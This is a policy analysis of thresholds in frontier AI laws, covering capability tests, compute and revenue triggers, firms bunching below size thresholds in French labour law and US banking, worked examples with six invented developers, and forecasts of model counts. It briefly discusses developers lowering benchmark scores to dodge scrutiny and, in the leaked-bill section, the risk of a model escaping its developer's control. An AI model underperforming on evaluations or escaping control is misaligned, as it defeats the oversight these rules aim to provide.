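Hobbhahn and colleagues would let developers run the tests, but if the regulator got substantially better results with the methods the developer said it used, the regulator's score would replace the developer's. This rule deals well with a developer that misreports its results or makes little effort. As written, it doesn't cover a regulator that gets a higher score by using better tools, which is the more likely way to discover a dangerous ability. A legislature could instead count the highest credible score, regardless of who obtained it or how.

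Using several tests at once makes cheating harder, provided the regulator runs them all. Hobbhahn and colleagues cite research in which three underlying factors explained 97 percent of the variation in models' capabilities. Because scores on different benchmarks move together closely, a model that excels at science and mathematics but fails at simple programming would attract scrutiny. Lowering every score by a consistent amount would be less conspicuous, but it would be harder and would hurt the product's reputation more.

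How a law combines test results matters as much as how many tests it uses. A weighted average suits the EU's question about general capability, but it lets low scores in some fields offset a high score in another. A model that is mediocre at everything except biology could stay below the threshold. Toh and Jain avoid this by assigning each model to the highest tier that any of their criteria indicates. They also count autonomy separately, because a system that can act for long periods without supervision can do more damage than an equally skilled one that only answers questions. This approach is safer for specialized dangers, but false alarms accumulate, as they do under the one-trait rule. Those false alarms are tolerable if they lead to another round of tests, but much less so if they lead to a ban.

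Defenders of capability scores also suggest using them only after a simpler metric has selected the models, as Heim and Koessler proposed for compute. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the Senate bill with a 10^26 threshold, follows this pattern. Developers above the threshold would have to join a federal testing program that includes simulated attacks and, where feasible, third-party assessments. They would know before training that tests were coming, so it would matter less that scores arrive late. A disputed score would affect only how strict their duties were, and they couldn't leave the program by scoring low on a test.

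This arrangement still depends on the filter, because nobody has to test a model that the filter leaves out. Government testers can partly make up for that with open-weight models, which they can download and examine without the developer's help. In the EU, a bad result could support a designation. Testers can't examine a model that a company keeps on its own servers this way unless the law already gives them access.

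## How firms behaved around size thresholds in banking and labour law

Frontier AI laws are too new to show whether developers deliberately stay below a threshold, but economists have measured how firms responded to older size thresholds in labour law and banking. French employers take on extra duties at 50 employees, and after the 2008 financial crisis regulators applied stricter rules to banks above certain sizes.

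### Detecting bunching

Bunching is an unusual cluster of firms just below a threshold. To detect it, researchers have to estimate how many firms would be there if the threshold didn't exist. They often rely on the fact that firm sizes roughly follow a power law:

N(n) = A × n^(−β)

Here N(n) is the number of firms with n employees, A is a constant, and β sets how quickly firms become rarer as size increases. Researchers fit this curve to firms with sizes well away from the threshold, since those close to it may have reacted to it. The amount of bunching is the number of firms just below the threshold minus the number the curve predicts there.

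In French tax returns for 2018, 1,213 firms reported 49 employees and 537 reported 50, a drop of 56 percent. The expected drop is about 4 percent if firm sizes follow a power law with an exponent (β) of 1.8, an estimate for French manufacturers.

The method depends on the curve being right, and something other than the law might cause bunching at the same size. A change in the law gives a better test, because bunching that the law caused should disappear when the threshold is removed.

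### French firms near 50 employees

A French firm that reaches 50 employees must, among other duties, set up a works council, a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing scheme. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) studied the effects of these duties using tax data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007, with its main estimates based on manufacturers in 2000. It found too many firms just below 50 employees, too few between 50 and about 58, and fewer large firms than the size distribution of small firms predicted. Of the firms with 49 employees, 12 percent stayed at that size for two years running, compared with 4 percent at 47 and 2 percent at 52.

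Garicano and colleagues calculated from these distortions that the duties were equivalent to a 2.3 percent tax on labor for large firms. They estimated the loss to the economy at 3.4 percent of GDP, or 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely to offset the cost. Firms just below the threshold apparently found ways to produce more without hiring. They invested more per worker, and their staff worked about 1,710 hours a year instead of the expected 1,650.

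Much of the spike in French firms reporting 49 employees came from under-reporting. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, recalculated each firm's headcount from payroll records, using the same definition as the tax form, and the spike disappeared. The share of firms that reported fewer employees than their payroll showed jumped from about 50 to 70 percent at the threshold. Firms with 50 employees tended to leave out one, firms with 51 two, and so on.

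Firms risked little by under-reporting their headcount on tax returns, because the tax authorities neither used the figure nor penalized errors in it. The labor code used a different headcount, which was hard to check. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu explain in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (2022) that calculating it required details of employment contracts that neither individual workers nor unions without a presence in the firm could obtain. The figure from the tax return was often the only public one. The share of firms with a works council rose from about 25 to 60 percent once the declared headcount passed 49, but hardly changed when the real headcount reached 50.

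This weakens but doesn't refute the claim that the threshold stunted growth. Firms that under-reported grew about as fast as comparable firms that didn't. However, Garicano and colleagues got similar cost estimates from payroll data, because their result depends mainly on the shortage of larger firms and less on the spike.

The most recent study suggests that the 50-employee threshold has a small effect over a wider range of firm sizes. Mikayelyan, Moura and Zbalah (2025), in *Comment se comportent les entreprises à l'approche des seuils d'effectif*, used payroll data for 2015 to 2022 and found no cluster of firms at 49 employees, but about 4,370 more firms than expected with between 30 and 49. If all of those had crossed the threshold, France would have had 13 to 15 percent more firms with at least 50 employees. The expected number comes from a fitted line, though, and the threshold may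 not be the only cause of the excess.

Since 2020, a French reform has delayed most of the duties that apply at 50 employees until a firm has been at or above that size for five consecutive years. One full calendar year below it restarts the count. Mikayelyan and colleagues saw no change among firms with 30 to 49 employees that they could attribute to the reform. The rule spares a firm that hires for a temporary rush, but it would suit frontier AI badly because a developer could release several generations of models before its duties began.

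### American banks near the Dodd-Frank thresholds

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added rules for American banks with more than $10 billion in assets and stricter ones above $50 billion, including higher capital requirements and regular stress tests. Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018), in *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, found that banks just below these thresholds increased their assets and loans more slowly than other banks and charged higher interest rates. The higher rates are consistent with banks saving their limited room to grow for the most profitable loans.

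*Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry* found that banks took in deposits more slowly as they approached $10 billion in assets, and that some then grew faster as they crossed the line, mainly by acquiring other banks. Nicoletti, a co-author, said in an interview quoted by Treasury News Network that a merger spreads the fixed cost of the new rules over more assets. If the rules cost $3 million a year, for example, a bank with $10.1 billion would pay about 3 cents per $100 of assets, while one with $15 billion would pay 2 cents. The threshold therefore gave banks a reason to stay below it for as long as they could and then to grow well past it.

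In 2019 regulators removed the $50 billion threshold and introduced new ones at $100 billion, $250 billion and $700 billion. The Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks*, published in April 2026, compares the distribution of bank sizes before and after the change, using data from 2016 to 2023. Before the change, about three quarters of the observations between $40 billion and $60 billion were below $50 billion, compared with half if they had been evenly spread. Afterward that share fell, and banks grew past $50 billion about twice as often. A new cluster formed below $100 billion, with many banks at around $90 billion, and a weaker cluster formed below $250 billion.

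The bunching moved with the thresholds, which is better evidence of a threshold effect than a single spike would be. Banks also kept growing, with five crossing $100 billion after the change, compared with four before. These numbers are tiny, though, and pandemic deposits and inflation were increasing bank assets anyway.

The Cleveland Fed also cites an estimate by Alvero, Ando and Xiao that the Dodd-Frank rules cost a bank with just over $50 billion in assets about $4 million a year. About $1 million of that came from the $50 billion threshold, and the rest from rules that began at $10 billion. They inferred these costs from the bunching, so the figures are the costs implied by banks' behavior. For a bank of that size, $1 million is 0.002 percent of its assets, so a threshold can evidently change behavior without being very expensive to cross.

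### Large banks at the end of the year

The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, scores the world's largest banks on 12 indicators of how much damage their failure would do, such as size and cross-border business. A bank that scores at least 130 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) counts as a global systemically important bank and must hold extra capital. The requirement rises with every further 100 points. Regulators calculate the score from year-end figures.

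*Does the G-SIB framework incentivise window-dressing behaviour* (Behn, Mangiante and colleagues, European Central Bank, 2018) reconstructed approximate quarterly scores for 97 euro-area banks, eight of them systemically important, from late 2014 to the end of 2017. In the last quarter of the year, scores fell by an average of 2.3 points across the sample and by a further 11.6 points at the eight systemically important banks. The total drop at those eight, about 14 points, is a seventh of the score gap between one capital requirement and the next.

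Among banks that had to report their scores, the drop was larger for those that had been within 20 or 30 points of a threshold the year before. This is the best evidence that banks were partly responding to the score, because they also have other reasons to look smaller in December. Separate rules limit their borrowing, and Behn and colleagues acknowledge that banks adjusted their year-end accounts even before the score existed.

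Repurchase agreements, or repos, make this easy. In a repo, a bank borrows by selling a security and promising to buy it back, usually the next day. It can let these loans lapse at the end of December and take out new ones in January. The ECB reported in December 2023 that repos at 22 large banks fell sharply at year-end. In the earlier study, banks with the most repos reduced their scores by 7.3 points more than the others.

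The Financial Services Forum, which represents the largest American banks, disputes that they do the same. Its *GSIB scores and window dressing* examined US data from 2018 to 2023 and found no clear case of systematic window dressing. The group has an interest in that answer, but both findings could be right, because American banks have to calculate their total exposure for the borrowing limit every day, while euro-area banks have to do so only at the end of each quarter. Behn and colleagues note that euro-area banks window-dress more than others, and attribute this largely to differences in reporting rules.

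### Rules that make avoidance harder

Averaging is the obvious remedy when firms time changes for a measurement date. Suppose a bank with $260 billion in assets sheds $20 billion for the last five days of the year. A year-end measure puts it at $240 billion, below the $250 billion threshold, but its daily average for the year is still $259.7 billion. In March 2026 the Federal Reserve proposed using averages for the American indicators it now measures on a single date.

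Training compute is less exposed to year-end manipulation because it is a running total, and a company can't undo operations it has already run. A company could easily manipulate a trigger based on the number of chips it owns on one day. Revenue also accumulates, but delaying a contract can postpone a company's obligations by a year under SB 53's calendar-year test, and by only about a month under the FRONTIER Act's rolling window.

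If a threshold counts affiliates' employees together, a company gains nothing by splitting up to stay below it. Garicano and colleagues found a less pronounced break at 50 employees when they combined the firms in each group, which could mean that some groups had divided their staff among subsidiaries. But Mikayelyan and colleagues found no unusual rise in the share of firms joining or forming a group as they approached 50. One explanation they offer is that French courts can treat related companies as a single unit and add up their employees. It is hard to tell whether that rule deterred splitting or whether few firms wanted to split anyway.

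A legislature can discourage firms from stopping just below a threshold by adding duties in steps as firms grow. If duties costing $4 million a year all begin at one threshold, a company saves that amount by staying under it. If they begin in four equal steps, the company saves only $1 million a year by staying just below the next step, and the largest companies still pay the full amount. The Congressional Research Service's *Over the Line* describes the trade-off in using a single size test, which is objective and transparent but creates a cliff.

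Consistent with this reasoning, the Cleveland Fed found stronger bunching at $100 billion, where banks face new kinds of requirements, than at $250 billion, where existing requirements mostly become stricter. By the same logic, the audit requirement gives a developer more reason to stay below $500 million in revenue in Illinois than in California.

Steps also weaken the incentive to merge, but fixed costs remain a problem. If a laboratory with $510 million in revenue pays as much for its audit as one with $50 billion, it can save money by selling itself to the larger one. The law would still cover the merged company, but the industry would be more concentrated. A legislature could reduce this incentive by allowing a simpler audit just above the threshold or charging fees in proportion to revenue.

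None of these measures helps if the company reports a false number. Askenazy and colleagues suggest that the French authorities check firm size against payroll records, which employers already have to file and can be fined for getting wrong. Audited revenue could serve the same purpose for AI developers. Training compute has no equivalent yet, so it is open to the same kind of misreporting as the French headcount.

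### How far the comparison goes

A bank gives up very little when it lets an overnight loan lapse. An AI developer that cuts a training run may end up with a weaker model, which should make avoidance less attractive. How much weaker depends on how far the run would have exceeded the threshold. A developer planning 1.1 × 10^26 operations would have to cut about 9 percent to get below the American threshold, which would raise the model's error by less than 2 percent on the curve that Pistillo and Villalobos used for fine-tuning. A developer planning 5 × 10^26 would have to cut 80 percent. It could make up some of the loss with better methods, much as French firms got more hours from their existing staff, but it would be taking a much bigger risk.

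The leading developers are also far above the revenue and spending thresholds, so the evidence from banks and French employers applies better to companies approaching a threshold for the first time.

AI regulators may never be able to measure firms bunching just below a threshold as economists have done elsewhere. The Cleveland Fed didn't test the $700 billion threshold because only six banks had assets between $600 billion and $800 billion. Brookings estimates that California's heavier duties apply to about as few companies in total. Training runs also tend to grow by large multiples from one generation to the next, so a developer may go from well below a threshold to well above it in one step. With so few cases, a regulator would have to examine a developer's records to find out whether a reported 9.5 × 10^25 operations was an honest result, a run deliberately cut short or a false figure.

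## Combining metrics, tested on six developers

Most frontier AI laws and bills use more than one metric, so a developer's duties depend on how the law combines them as well as on where it sets each threshold. A law may cover only developers that cross every threshold, or any developer that crosses at least one. Some thresholds only change how heavy a developer's duties are.

### "And", "or" and stages

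Suppose a compute test misses 20 percent of dangerous developers and wrongly covers 10 percent of harmless ones, while a revenue test misses 30 percent and wrongly covers 40 percent. If the two tests make their errors independently, combining them gives these results:

| Rule | Dangerous developers missed | Harmless developers covered |
|---|---|---|
| Compute test alone | 20% | 10% |
| Revenue test alone | 30% | 40% |
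| Compute and revenue | 44% | 4% |
| Compute or revenue | 6% | 46% |

The percentages are invented, but requiring both tests can never cover more developers than using one test alone, and accepting either can never cover fewer. The differences would be smaller with real developers, because large training runs cost money, so companies that pass one test often pass the other.

Joining the tests with "and" rather than "or" also makes the duties easier to avoid, because a company only has to get below one threshold. A developer with slightly more than $500 million in revenue and a model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations can leave California's upper tier by delaying one contract. Under "or", it would also have to cut its training run by a third. But "and" is easier on small firms, since a startup that knows it earned $20 million can rule out the heavier duties without calculating anything else.

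Requiring developers to meet every threshold does less harm if the obligations are tiered. SB 53 uses compute alone for its basic duties and adds revenue only for the heavier ones, so a developer that meets the compute threshold but not the revenue threshold still has to report critical incidents. In a two-stage design like the one Heim and Koessler proposed, one metric selects the developers and another, usually a capability test, decides what they must do. The second stage can correct the error if the first selects a harmless model, but not if the first misses a dangerous one.

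The EU AI Act can correct both errors, because rebuttal can remove harmless models and designation can add dangerous ones. But each mechanism requires a decision about a particular model, so a developer can't always predict the outcome.

### Anthropic's formula

Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework*, a proposal written mainly for the US federal government, in June. It would cover a developer if:

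C > 10^25 and (R > $500 million or S > $1 billion)

Here C is the training compute of the developer's models in FLOP, R is its annual revenue from AI, and S is its annual spending on AI research and development. The "or" covers a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing, which a revenue test would miss. The "and" excludes a university or small startup that trains one fairly large model.

The framework uses compute as a proxy for dangerous capability. It says the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall, in which case a capability threshold might make sense. The low compute threshold fits a concern Anthropic raised earlier, when it endorsed SB 53. Anthropic called 10^26 an acceptable starting point but warned that it might miss some powerful models.

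Unlike SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's formula has no lower tier. A covered developer must publish a safety framework, issue a risk report at least every six months, maintain a security program and regularly engage an independent evaluator. A developer that does not meet both halves of the formula has none of these duties. A startup with a model trained using 1.2 × 10^26 operations, $100 million in AI revenue and $600 million in research spending would have basic duties under California's SB 53 but none under Anthropic's proposal.

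The framework's wording would need work before a court could apply it. The framework refers to "AI-derived" revenue, while Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which introduces it, refers to "AI-related" revenue, a broader term that could include advertising that AI helped to target. The scope provisions define neither term, and they don't mention affiliates, so a group could argue that each subsidiary's spending counts separately. They also cover companies that "develop AI models requiring more than" 10^25 FLOP, without explaining whether a company that fine-tunes someone else's model must count the compute used for the original training.

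### The leaked bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft kept the compute threshold. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), it classifies models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier systems.

The draft bill probably kept the June framework's revenue and spending conditions, but the evidence is indirect. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, called the draft "a translation of those ideas into legislative language", referring to the framework (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). A faithful translation would have kept both conditions. But Cimino added that the draft left out some of what Anthropic would like to see in law, and neither his statement nor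 the 24/7 Wall St. summary confirms that a company still had to meet a revenue or spending test.

The draft also sets a separate test for blocking a model. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the government could block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court. A company could therefore be well above the compute threshold and face evaluations for years without coming close to meeting this test.

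The draft's coverage matters more because the draft would override some state laws. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois act among them. If the draft uses Anthropic's formula and also displaces state duties for companies the formula leaves out, the startup with the 1.2 × 10^26 model would lose its basic duties in California and have no federal duties in their place. Cimino conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Hashim and colleagues reported that the three main federal bills in early December, including Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, would not override stronger state laws.

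### Sacks's objection

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticized the draft on October 17, writing that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but that "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On November 30, he argued that the 10^25-FLOP threshold is about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP of leading models, and that smaller developers would find the costs harder to absorb, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

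He is right that a startup could afford 10^25 operations. At $2 per chip-hour and the middle chip speed used earlier for SB 1047, a run of that size costs about $14 million, compared with $1.4 billion for 10^27. Without the revenue and spending conditions, the draft could cover many companies that are not frontier laboratories.

His claim is much too broad once the other conditions are included. A company would also need more than $500 million in annual AI revenue, or research spending equal to the cost of about 70 such runs a year. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* predicts that the June formula will cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and potentially Meta. That list is probably too short, since any other technology giant that trains its own large model could qualify, but the formula would still not cover most of Silicon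 Valley.

Cesar Fernandez, who manages Anthropic's relations with state and local governments, told WIRED that it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting" a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue. Whether that is true depends largely on what counts as a startup, because the same article describes Anthropic as one.

The strongest part of Sacks's objection is the word "eventually," because the spread of AI through ordinary software could widen the law's reach much faster than inflation. If most software companies come to earn most of their revenue from products with AI in them, the $500 million condition will exclude only the smaller ones. A maker of accounting software with $600 million in revenue might then fine-tune an open model that another company trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the original training counts, the accounting software company is a covered developer, although it may have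 spent less than $1 million on its own training. Inflation is a minor concern by comparison. The framework adjusts the revenue figure for it but not the spending figure, and at 3 percent inflation $1 billion would be worth about $740 million in today's money after ten years.

Congress could prevent that by counting only the compute a company uses itself, or by copying the EU's one-third rule for modifications. Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would help less, because the companies that train open models will probably cross that line too. It would also exempt developers whose own models used between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP.

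Sacks's comparison with 10^27 also assumes that a model trained with a hundredth of the compute is much less dangerous, but DeepSeek-V3.2's test scores give reason to doubt that.

### Six invented developers

The six invented companies below show how these formulas work in practice. All their models are general-purpose, and B and F spend far less than $1 billion a year on AI.

| Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | Money per year | Other facts |
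|---|---|---|---|
| A: laboratory without customers | 3 × 10^26 | No revenue; $2 billion in AI spending | No public service |
| B: efficient newcomer | 8 × 10^24, by distillation | $30 million in revenue | Top test scores; search service with 60 million monthly EU users |
| C: conglomerate | 1.2 × 10^26 | $200 billion in revenue; AI spending not fixed | Weak model, used only internally |
| D: open-weight developer | 2 × 10^25 | $5 billion in group revenue outside AI; $1.2 billion in AI spending | Anyone can download the model |
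| E: leading laboratory | Above every threshold | Above every threshold | Popular chatbot that searches the web |
| F: startup | Adds 2 × 10^24 to another company's 5 × 10^25 model | Small | No large public service |

The next table uses the July version of the FRONTIER Act. "Basic" and "heavier" refer to each law's tiers, and "uncertain" means the wording or a missing fact leaves the answer open.

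| Developer | EU presumption of systemic risk | California SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's formula | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes if released in the EU; uncertain if kept internal | Basic | Basic | Yes | No |
| B | No, but the Commission could designate it | No | No | No | Yes, if the Commission classes it as a search engine |
| C | Uncertain | Heavier | Basic or heavier, depending on AI spending | Uncertain | No |
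| D | Yes | No | No | Probably | No |
| E | Yes | Heavier | Heaviest | Yes | Yes, once designated |
| F | No | No | No | No | No |

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act cover the same three developers because both start from a threshold of 10^26 operations. They differ only in how much they require of those developers. The five regimes do not differ in how they treat E, which any sensible rule would cover, or F.

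### Money without customers

Developer A has spent up to $6 billion over three years, six times what the FRONTIER Act requires for its middle tier, but it stays in the Act's lowest tier because it has no revenue. The result is the same under SB 53, which has no spending test. Only Anthropic's formula gives A the full set of duties, because spending alone can satisfy its money test.

The difference would shrink quickly once A started selling. It would enter the FRONTIER Act's middle tier at the start of the month after it earned its first $51 million in revenue. In California, it would stay in the lower tier until the year after its sales passed $500 million.

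Congress could try to cover A sooner by replacing "and" with "or" between the bill's revenue and spending tests. That would put A in the middle tier, but it would also put C, a conglomerate with one weak internal model, in the top tier, because C's 36-month revenue of $600 billion is 120 times that tier's minimum. C would then need continuing assessment by a licensed outside organization. Removing the revenue test from the middle tier instead would move A up without affecting C. The added obligations would fall on startups that have spent $1 billion of investors' money before selling much, and there are probably few of those.

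If A keeps its model to itself, the EU result is uncertain because the AI Act's duties generally begin when a provider puts a model on the market. The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act defines a foundation model as one "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce", and A could similarly argue that a model used only for private research falls outside this definition. That argument would probably fail because American courts read interstate commerce broadly, particularly if A buys chips and electricity across state lines. The bill also requires a large developer's safety framework to cover decisions about using a model internally, which counts against A's reading. Congress could settle the point by adding internal use to the definition of a foundation model.

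### A capable model below the threshold

Developer B has one of the most capable models in the comparison, yet none of the four AI-specific triggers applies to it automatically. B illustrates the warning in *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) that better training methods may make compute thresholds less relevant to regulators' goals.

The EU comes closest to covering B. B's 8 × 10^24 FLOP is within 30 percent of the threshold, which is the error the European Commission permits, so a careful provider might already be talking to the AI Office. B must also count the compute its teacher model used to generate private training data, though not the compute used to train the teacher. This is unlikely to change the result. If the teacher uses 100 billion parameters for each token, it needs about 2 × 10^11 operations per token. It would have to generate 10 trillion tokens to add the missing 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and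 distillation normally takes billions.

The Commission could still designate B. B's test scores and large number of users both favor designation, but the act doesn't require it. Unless the Commission designates B, B has only the lighter duties that apply to any general-purpose model.

Anthropic's suggested capability threshold would not be enough to cover B. If capability replaced compute and the rest of the formula stayed the same, B would pass the capability test but fail the money test, with $30 million in revenue and modest spending. To cover B, a legislature would have to let sufficiently dangerous capabilities trigger some duties regardless of what the company earns or spends.

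The Digital Services Act covers B for a different reason. B has 60 million users, well above the threshold of 45 million. Now that the Commission has designated ChatGPT, B would find it hard to argue that a service that searches the web with a language model is not a search engine. B could still dispute how many of its users receive answers based on a search. If designated, B would have to assess risks such as illegal content and effects on elections. It would not have to find out whether the model helps people make weapons, unless the Commission treats that as one of the service's systemic risks.

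### A weak model and a rich owner

C is almost the reverse of B. SB 53 gives it the heavier duties because its compute and company revenue are both above their thresholds, and the law has no capability test. C has to publish a safety framework and send summaries of internal-use risks to the state. These should be short for a weak model.

Under the FRONTIER Act, C's tier depends on its whole group's AI spending. The training run cost about $167 million at $2 per chip-hour, a sixth of the minimum for the middle tier. But the bill counts all AI development, so C must add its AI work on fraud detection, robots and delivery routes. If C spends 0.2 percent of its revenue on AI development, it reaches the middle tier, with $400 million a year and $1.2 billion over 36 months. It would have to spend about 1.7 percent to reach the top tier.

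The spending test in Anthropic's formula requires $1 billion in one year, so C, a conglomerate that spends $400 million a year, would fail it but could still qualify through revenue. C's savings from using the model aren't revenue, but sales of products that the model helped to design might count as AI-derived revenue, and more easily as AI-related revenue. A narrower reading would exclude those sales and leave C outside the formula, which seems the better result for a weak model.

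The EU result is uncertain for two reasons. C could argue that it has never put the model on the market. If the Commission rejected that, C could try to rebut the presumption by showing that the model is far less capable than the leading ones. It would have a good case if independent testers had run the model properly, but C would bear the burden of proof.

### The tenfold gap

The rules give different results for D mainly because the EU and Anthropic set the compute threshold at 10^25 and the American laws set it at 10^26. D's group revenue of $5 billion is ten times California's revenue threshold, but that makes no difference until D crosses the 10^26 compute threshold. D's open release doesn't remove the EU presumption.

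If D's next model takes 1.1 × 10^26 operations, D would go straight from no duties to California's upper tier and the FRONTIER Act's middle tier, with $15 billion in revenue and $3.6 billion in spending over 36 months. Tiers based on company size don't give a large company a gradual start, because it has usually passed the revenue and spending tests before it trains its first frontier model.

Whether Anthropic's formula covers D depends on what the $1.2 billion paid for. If $300 million went to running models for employees and customers, D spent only $900 million on research and development, and the formula doesn't cover it. D's revenue wouldn't change that, because none of it comes from AI. A company this close to the threshold could choose its accounting categories to stay below it, and the framework has no rule for dividing the cost of shared data centers.

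The Digital Services Act doesn't apply to D because model downloads don't count as users of a search engine or platform. The Act could apply only if D ran its own service, such as a website where people use the model to search the web.

### A small addition to a large model

F's finished model has used 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP in total, but F added only about 2 × 10^24 of that. This is 4 percent of the original training compute, far below the EU's one-third limit for modifications. If F didn't know the original figure, a substitute limit of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP would apply, and F would still be below it.

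Neither American law covers F, because even the combined total is below 10^26 operations. Their application would be less clear if the original model had taken 9.9 × 10^25 operations, since F's addition would bring the total to 1.01 × 10^26. F should still be exempt under SB 53, because the test is whether the developer itself has used, or intends to use, enough computing power. The FRONTIER Act covers an entity that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" above the threshold, and its count includes the original run as well as later fine-tuning. This could mean either that F becomes a frontier developer by spending about $3 million on its own computing, or that F is covered only if it supplied the whole amount of computing power itself.

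Under Anthropic's formula, F is exempt because its revenue and spending are small, whichever way the compute is counted. If its product earned $600 million a year, its exemption would depend on whether F was considered to have developed a 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP model or only a 2 × 10^24 FLOP addition to one.

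## Who may change the number, and in which direction

Developer D has no duties in California only because the legislature chose 10^26 operations over 10^25, so whoever may change that figure can change which developers the law covers. The law's reach also shifts if the figure stays fixed. Companies train more large models every year, which pushes more of them over the threshold, an effect that Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) calls "scope creep". Efficiency gains could also let developers train more capable and riskier models below 10^26, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* predicts that a static threshold will miss efficient new models while still flagging older, inefficient ones.

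### A forecast to 2028

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated how many released models would exceed various compute thresholds by the end of 2028. They started with the total compute that companies use for AI. One forecast put its growth at 3.4-fold a year, while historical data suggested 6.3-fold. They gave the lower figure three times the weight of the higher one, which produced a growth rate of 4.1-fold a year. They then assigned 40 percent of the compute in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028, to training models for release. The rest would go to experiments, serving customers and other uses.

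Kumar and Manning's last step was to divide the training compute among models of different sizes. In 2023 the models in their data used 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP in total, and the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, used 5 × 10^25. About 90 percent of the total went to models within a factor of ten of Gemini Ultra. They assumed that this pattern would continue, varied the largest model's share of the total, and ran the simulation 1,000 times. The table gives their median for the cumulative number of models, with the 90 percent interval in brackets.

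| End of year | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

The number of new models above the EU threshold also rises each year, from about 32 in 2026 to about 48 in 2028, calculated by subtracting each year's median from the next.

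Kumar and Manning tested the method on 2020 through 2023, and their intervals contained every actual count. The test is weak because they had fitted the method to data that included those years. Their figures also don't directly measure the number of regulated models. Some of the models will never reach the EU market, while companies that modify a covered model may acquire duties without appearing in the count. In California, where the heavier duties mostly fall on companies, a laboratory that releases five models still needs only one safety framework.

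### The models counted so far

Epoch AI lists 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and another 22 that are probably below that figure but might not be. The newest entries, such as Claude Opus 4 and the video generator Veo 3, date from spring 2025, so 33 is a minimum. The list omits GPT-5 and Grok 4, although Epoch elsewhere estimates that both took well over 10^25 FLOP. A count of 33 in mid-2025 fits a forecast of 23 for the end of 2024 and 45 for the end of 2025, but it is too early to test the forecast of 77 for the end of 2026.

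Only two models on the list, Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26), have estimates above 10^26. Adding Grok 4 would make three, which is the bottom of Kumar and Manning's range for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a median projection of around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Its conservative scenario gives about 10 for 2027, and its aggressive scenario about 80. The median of around 30 is close to Kumar and Manning's 24, but both forecasts use Epoch's database, so they could share its errors.

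Outsiders can't count these models with much confidence. Epoch rates only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision. When developers disclose too little, Epoch often infers compute from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It thinks training Claude Opus 4 probably took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, a range that includes the American threshold.

### The European Commission's power

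Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the European Commission must amend the compute threshold when necessary to reflect "the state of the art", such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. It does this by delegated act, a rule it adopts itself under a power in the original law. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can block the change within three months, and either can extend that period by three more.

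The Commission may raise or lower the threshold. Because the act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, a threshold that reflects the state of the art would normally rise as those models' training runs grow. It would fall if better algorithms let models trained with less compute keep matching the most advanced ones.

Political pressure has been to raise the threshold. According to MLex, the French government asked the Commission to review it urgently, along with the other criteria for systemic risk. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to ease the burden on local firms. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the threshold and giving providers a way to rebut the classification. The Commission planned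 to brief member states that September. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, asked for 10^26, arguing that 10^25 would cover less capable models than the act had intended.

Raising the threshold tenfold, from 10^25 to 10^26, would put it above 23 of the 25 models for which Epoch's list gives a numerical estimate. These include GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Mistral Large and Mistral Large 2. Mistral is a French company, which helps explain the French interest.

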